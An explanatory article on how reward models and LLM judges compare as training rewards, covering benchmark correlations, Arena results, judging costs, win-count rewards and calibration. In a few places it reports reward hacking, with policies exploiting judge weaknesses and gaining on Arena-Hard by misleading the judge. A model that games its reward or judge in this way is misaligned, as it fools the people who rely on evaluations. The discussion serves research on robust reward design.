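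A common precaution against reward hacking is to penalise the policy for moving far from its starting point, but this didn't help in either study. Liu and colleagues tried four penalty strengths with the 14-billion-parameter judge, and the policy's grades from gpt-oss-120b still fell. Raychev and colleagues got the highest rating with the weakest penalty they tried.

### Best-of-N sampling and reinforcement learning

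Benchmark accuracy is more useful for predicting how well a judge chooses among finished answers. For *RewardBench 2*, the Allen Institute had one model write 16 answers to each question in seven tests of maths, coding, knowledge and instruction following. Each of 113 reward models then picked the answer it rated best. The reward models' benchmark scores had a correlation of 0.87 with the average quality of their picks. The reward models ranged from weak to strong, which makes a high correlation easier to get, so the benchmark may be less reliable for choosing among the strongest ones.

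The writer in this test doesn't learn from the judge, so it can't adapt to the judge's mistakes. But a judge still has more chances to go wrong when it chooses from more answers. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) reports that many reward models started picking worse programs as the number of candidates grew towards 32.

The institute also used 17 of its reward models for reinforcement learning with PPO, an older algorithm than GRPO. The starting policy was Tulu 3 8B before any preference training, which averaged 54.1 on nine tests. Very weak reward models produced weaker policies, but those with RewardBench 2 scores from 49.8 to 68.5 gave about the same result, close to the 60.3 that an existing version of the policy had reached through DPO.

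Some of the highest-scoring reward models did much worse than that because they were built from a different model than the policy was. Tulu 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct share a base model but were then trained differently. Training the Tulu policy with a reward model built from the Instruct version gave poor results, whatever the reward model's benchmark score. Training the reward model on different prompts from the policy's also hurt results, though less. The institute therefore advises developers to apply the method behind a high-scoring reward model to their own model instead of downloading the reward model itself.

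### Nine reward models and 12,190 votes

Frick and colleagues had people judge the trained policies. Their benchmark, Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE), includes the correctness test on which J1 and DeepSeek-GRM were compared with other judges, as well as 16,038 human votes from Chatbot Arena. To find out which scores matter, they used each of nine scalar reward models to train a separate copy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The original Llama wrote 16 answers to each of 8,000 prompts. For each reward model, they used the answer it ranked highest as the chosen answer and a lower-ranked one as the rejected answer, then trained a copy on these pairs with DPO. Visitors to Chatbot Arena then compared the trained models' answers without knowing which model wrote which.

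| Policy | Arena score |
|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B, for comparison | 1228 |
| Trained with Athene-RM-70B | 1216 |
| Trained with InternLM2-7B | 1204 |
| Trained with ArmoRM-8B | 1189 |
| Original Llama-3.1-8B | 1178 |
| Trained with Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 1173 |
| Trained with Nemotron-4-340B | 1172 |

The margin of error is about ten points either way. Five of the nine reward models raised the score, and the other four, including the largest (340 billion parameters), left it about the same. Among these nine, those with higher scores on the original RewardBench tended to produce worse policies.

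Frick and colleagues found that plain accuracy on the human votes was the best predictor of the final scores, with a correlation of 0.77. The correlation rose to 0.80 when they looked at a reward model's weaker categories. They suggest that a good average isn't enough because a policy can exploit a weakness in any one area. With only nine models, though, the usual 95 per cent interval around 0.77 runs from about 0.2 to 0.95.

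These results are more encouraging about accuracy than those from RewardBench 2, possibly because of the training method. Frick and colleagues fixed all the answer pairs before training began, so the judge never scored new kinds of answers produced by the policies during training. That makes the experiment closer to best-of-N sampling than to reinforcement learning. It may also explain why the InternLM2 model could improve a Llama policy despite coming from a different model family.

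The training experiment did not include any prompted judges. Prompted GPT-4o agreed with the human votes 67.7 per cent of the time and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 67.3 per cent, slightly more often than Athene-RM-70B (66.6 per cent), the reward model used to train the best policy.

### Judging 16 answers

Reinforcement learning usually compares several answers to the same prompt, and the computation needed to judge them depends on the method. For 16 answers, a scalar model computes 16 scores and writes no text. A pointwise judge also needs 16 calls, but may write hundreds of words in each. A pairwise judge needs 16 × 15 / 2 = 120 calls to compare every pair, or 240 if it compares each pair in both orders.

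Li and colleagues give a price of about 1.2 cents per judgment for GPT-6 Astra. At that price, 16 grades per prompt cost 19 cents, and 240 comparisons per prompt cost $2.88. For a training run that uses 7,500 prompts once each, judging costs about $1,440 with grades and $21,600 with comparisons.

Small judges need much less compute, but they still take time to run. Liu and colleagues set aside 32 GPUs for their reasoning judges and another 32 for training the policy. With eight answers per prompt, replacing a pointwise judge with a pairwise one made training about six times slower.

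### Turning verdicts into rewards

GRPO needs a numerical reward for each answer, which a written verdict such as "A is better" doesn't provide. For grades, Liu and colleagues computed a score by averaging the possible grades, weighted by the judge's probability for each. For pairwise verdicts, the reward can be the judge's probability of choosing an answer over a fixed comparison answer. But a judge that reasons before giving its verdict often puts nearly all its probability on one option, so a narrow win gets almost the same reward as a clear one.

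Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *RRC*, use only the verdicts and count wins. In one version, the policy's answers compete with one another:

$$r_i = \alpha \times (\text{number of other answers that answer } i \text{ beats})$$

where $\alpha$ is a constant. With four answers and consistent verdicts, the win counts are 3, 2, 1 and 0. GRPO's scaling turns them into +1.34, +0.45, −0.45 and −1.34.

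A judge's verdicts may be inconsistent, preferring answer A to B, B to C, and C to A, which gives each answer one win. To break the cycle, the researchers ask for several verdicts on each pair and discard the least certain result. If A beats B 8–0, B beats C 6–2, and C beats A 5–3, they discard the last result and rank the answers A, B, C.

In the other version, the judge compares each of the policy's answers with a fixed set of *anchor* answers from an earlier model, and the reward is the number of anchors the answer beats. The table compares these rewards for training an 8-billion-parameter Llama policy. All the judges were trained from Llama-3.1-8B on the same 40,500 human-labelled comparisons, but the written judges were also trained on the annotators' reasons.

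| Reward | AlpacaEval 2 | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|
| None (policy before reinforcement learning) | 27.4 | 38.8 |
| Scalar model's score | 33.2 | 42.0 |
| Written judge, probability of its verdict | 35.8 | 41.2 |
| Written judge without reasoning, probability of its verdict | 35.1 | 43.6 |
| Written judge, wins among the policy's answers | 38.7 | 46.4 |
| Written judge, wins against anchors | 39.4 | 47.8 |
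| Written judge, wins against anchors, eight votes each | 41.3 | 48.6 |

When the reward was a probability, the written judge was little better than the scalar model, and slightly worse on maths. When the reward was a count of wins, the written judge was about four to six points ahead on both tests, even with a single verdict per pair. The gain on MATH-500 is the stronger evidence because the answers can be checked against a key. AlpacaEval 2 uses a language model as its judge, so a policy could in principle gain there by misleading the judge, as Liu and colleagues' policies did on Arena-Hard.

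When answers are ranked only against one another, win counts don't reflect how much better one answer is than another, although Wang and colleagues argue that they do. Four nearly identical answers get the same 3, 2, 1 and 0 wins as four very different ones. Anchors avoid this problem, since four similar answers tend to beat the same anchors and earn similar rewards.

The paper presents anchors as a way to save calls, but the saving depends on the number of answers. Comparing each of 16 answers with eight anchors takes 128 calls, slightly more than the 120 needed to compare every pair once. With 64 answers, it takes 512 calls instead of 2,016. If the verdicts are consistent, sorting takes even fewer calls, since a standard algorithm can rank 16 answers with at most 49 comparisons.

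### Calibrated rewards

A calibrated judge's probability of 0.8 means the same thing on every question, whereas a scalar model's scores are comparable only between answers to the same question. In *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026) converted the raw scores of Skywork's 8-billion-parameter model into probabilities with the usual Bradley–Terry curve. The probabilities averaged 0.90, but only 47 per cent of the answers were correct.

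A small set of labelled answers is often enough to correct a judge's probabilities. Agnihotri and Kapoor used *Platt scaling*, which has two adjustable constants:

$$r = \sigma\!\left(a \log\frac{p}{1-p} + b\right), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here $p$ is the judge's probability and $r$ is the corrected one. For their own judge, the best fit on 1,024 labelled maths answers was $a = 1.036$ and $b = -0.556$, which lowers a probability of 0.8 to about 0.71. The correction never changes which of two answers scores higher, so it can't fix wrong rankings.

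FuturixAI makes a judge that reads a written question and returns only a probability, like the Jev judge from the safety experiments. Its researchers compared it with a prompted judge that used the same 27-billion-parameter Qwen model, whose scores they took from its token probabilities and corrected with the same labels. Each judge provided the reward for training a Qwen3-1.7B policy on maths problems for 100 steps. The judges were not given the correct answers, but the researchers had them and could measure calibration error, the average gap between the stated probability and the actual share of correct answers, as the policy changed.

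| Reward | Policy's accuracy on MATH-500 | Calibration error during training |
|---|---|---|
| None (original policy) | 72.2 | – |
| Random | 72.8 | – |
| Prompted judge | 75.5 | 0.141 |
| FuturixAI's trained judge | 76.8 | 0.074 |
| Right or wrong, from the answer key | 76.9 | – |

The trained judge worked about as well as the answer key as a training reward, and there were no signs of reward hacking with either judge. The trained judge had half the calibration error of the prompted judge. The policy trained with it was 1.3 points more accurate than the one trained with the prompted judge, but that difference could be due to chance. One reason the better probabilities made so little difference is that in 57 per cent of the groups, the policy's eight answers were all right or all wrong, so the judge had nothing useful to rank.

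Good calibration on one set of problems may not carry over to another. Agnihotri and Kapoor trained a policy only on problems that the original model usually failed, using a judge that now also gave partial credit for correct early steps. The judge gave answers an average probability of 0.28 of being correct, but only 17 per cent were. The policy's accuracy rose to 74.1 per cent, compared with 75.3 per cent when trained with the answer key, a gap that could also be due to chance. They ran each experiment once, only on maths, and did not train a policy with a scalar reward model.
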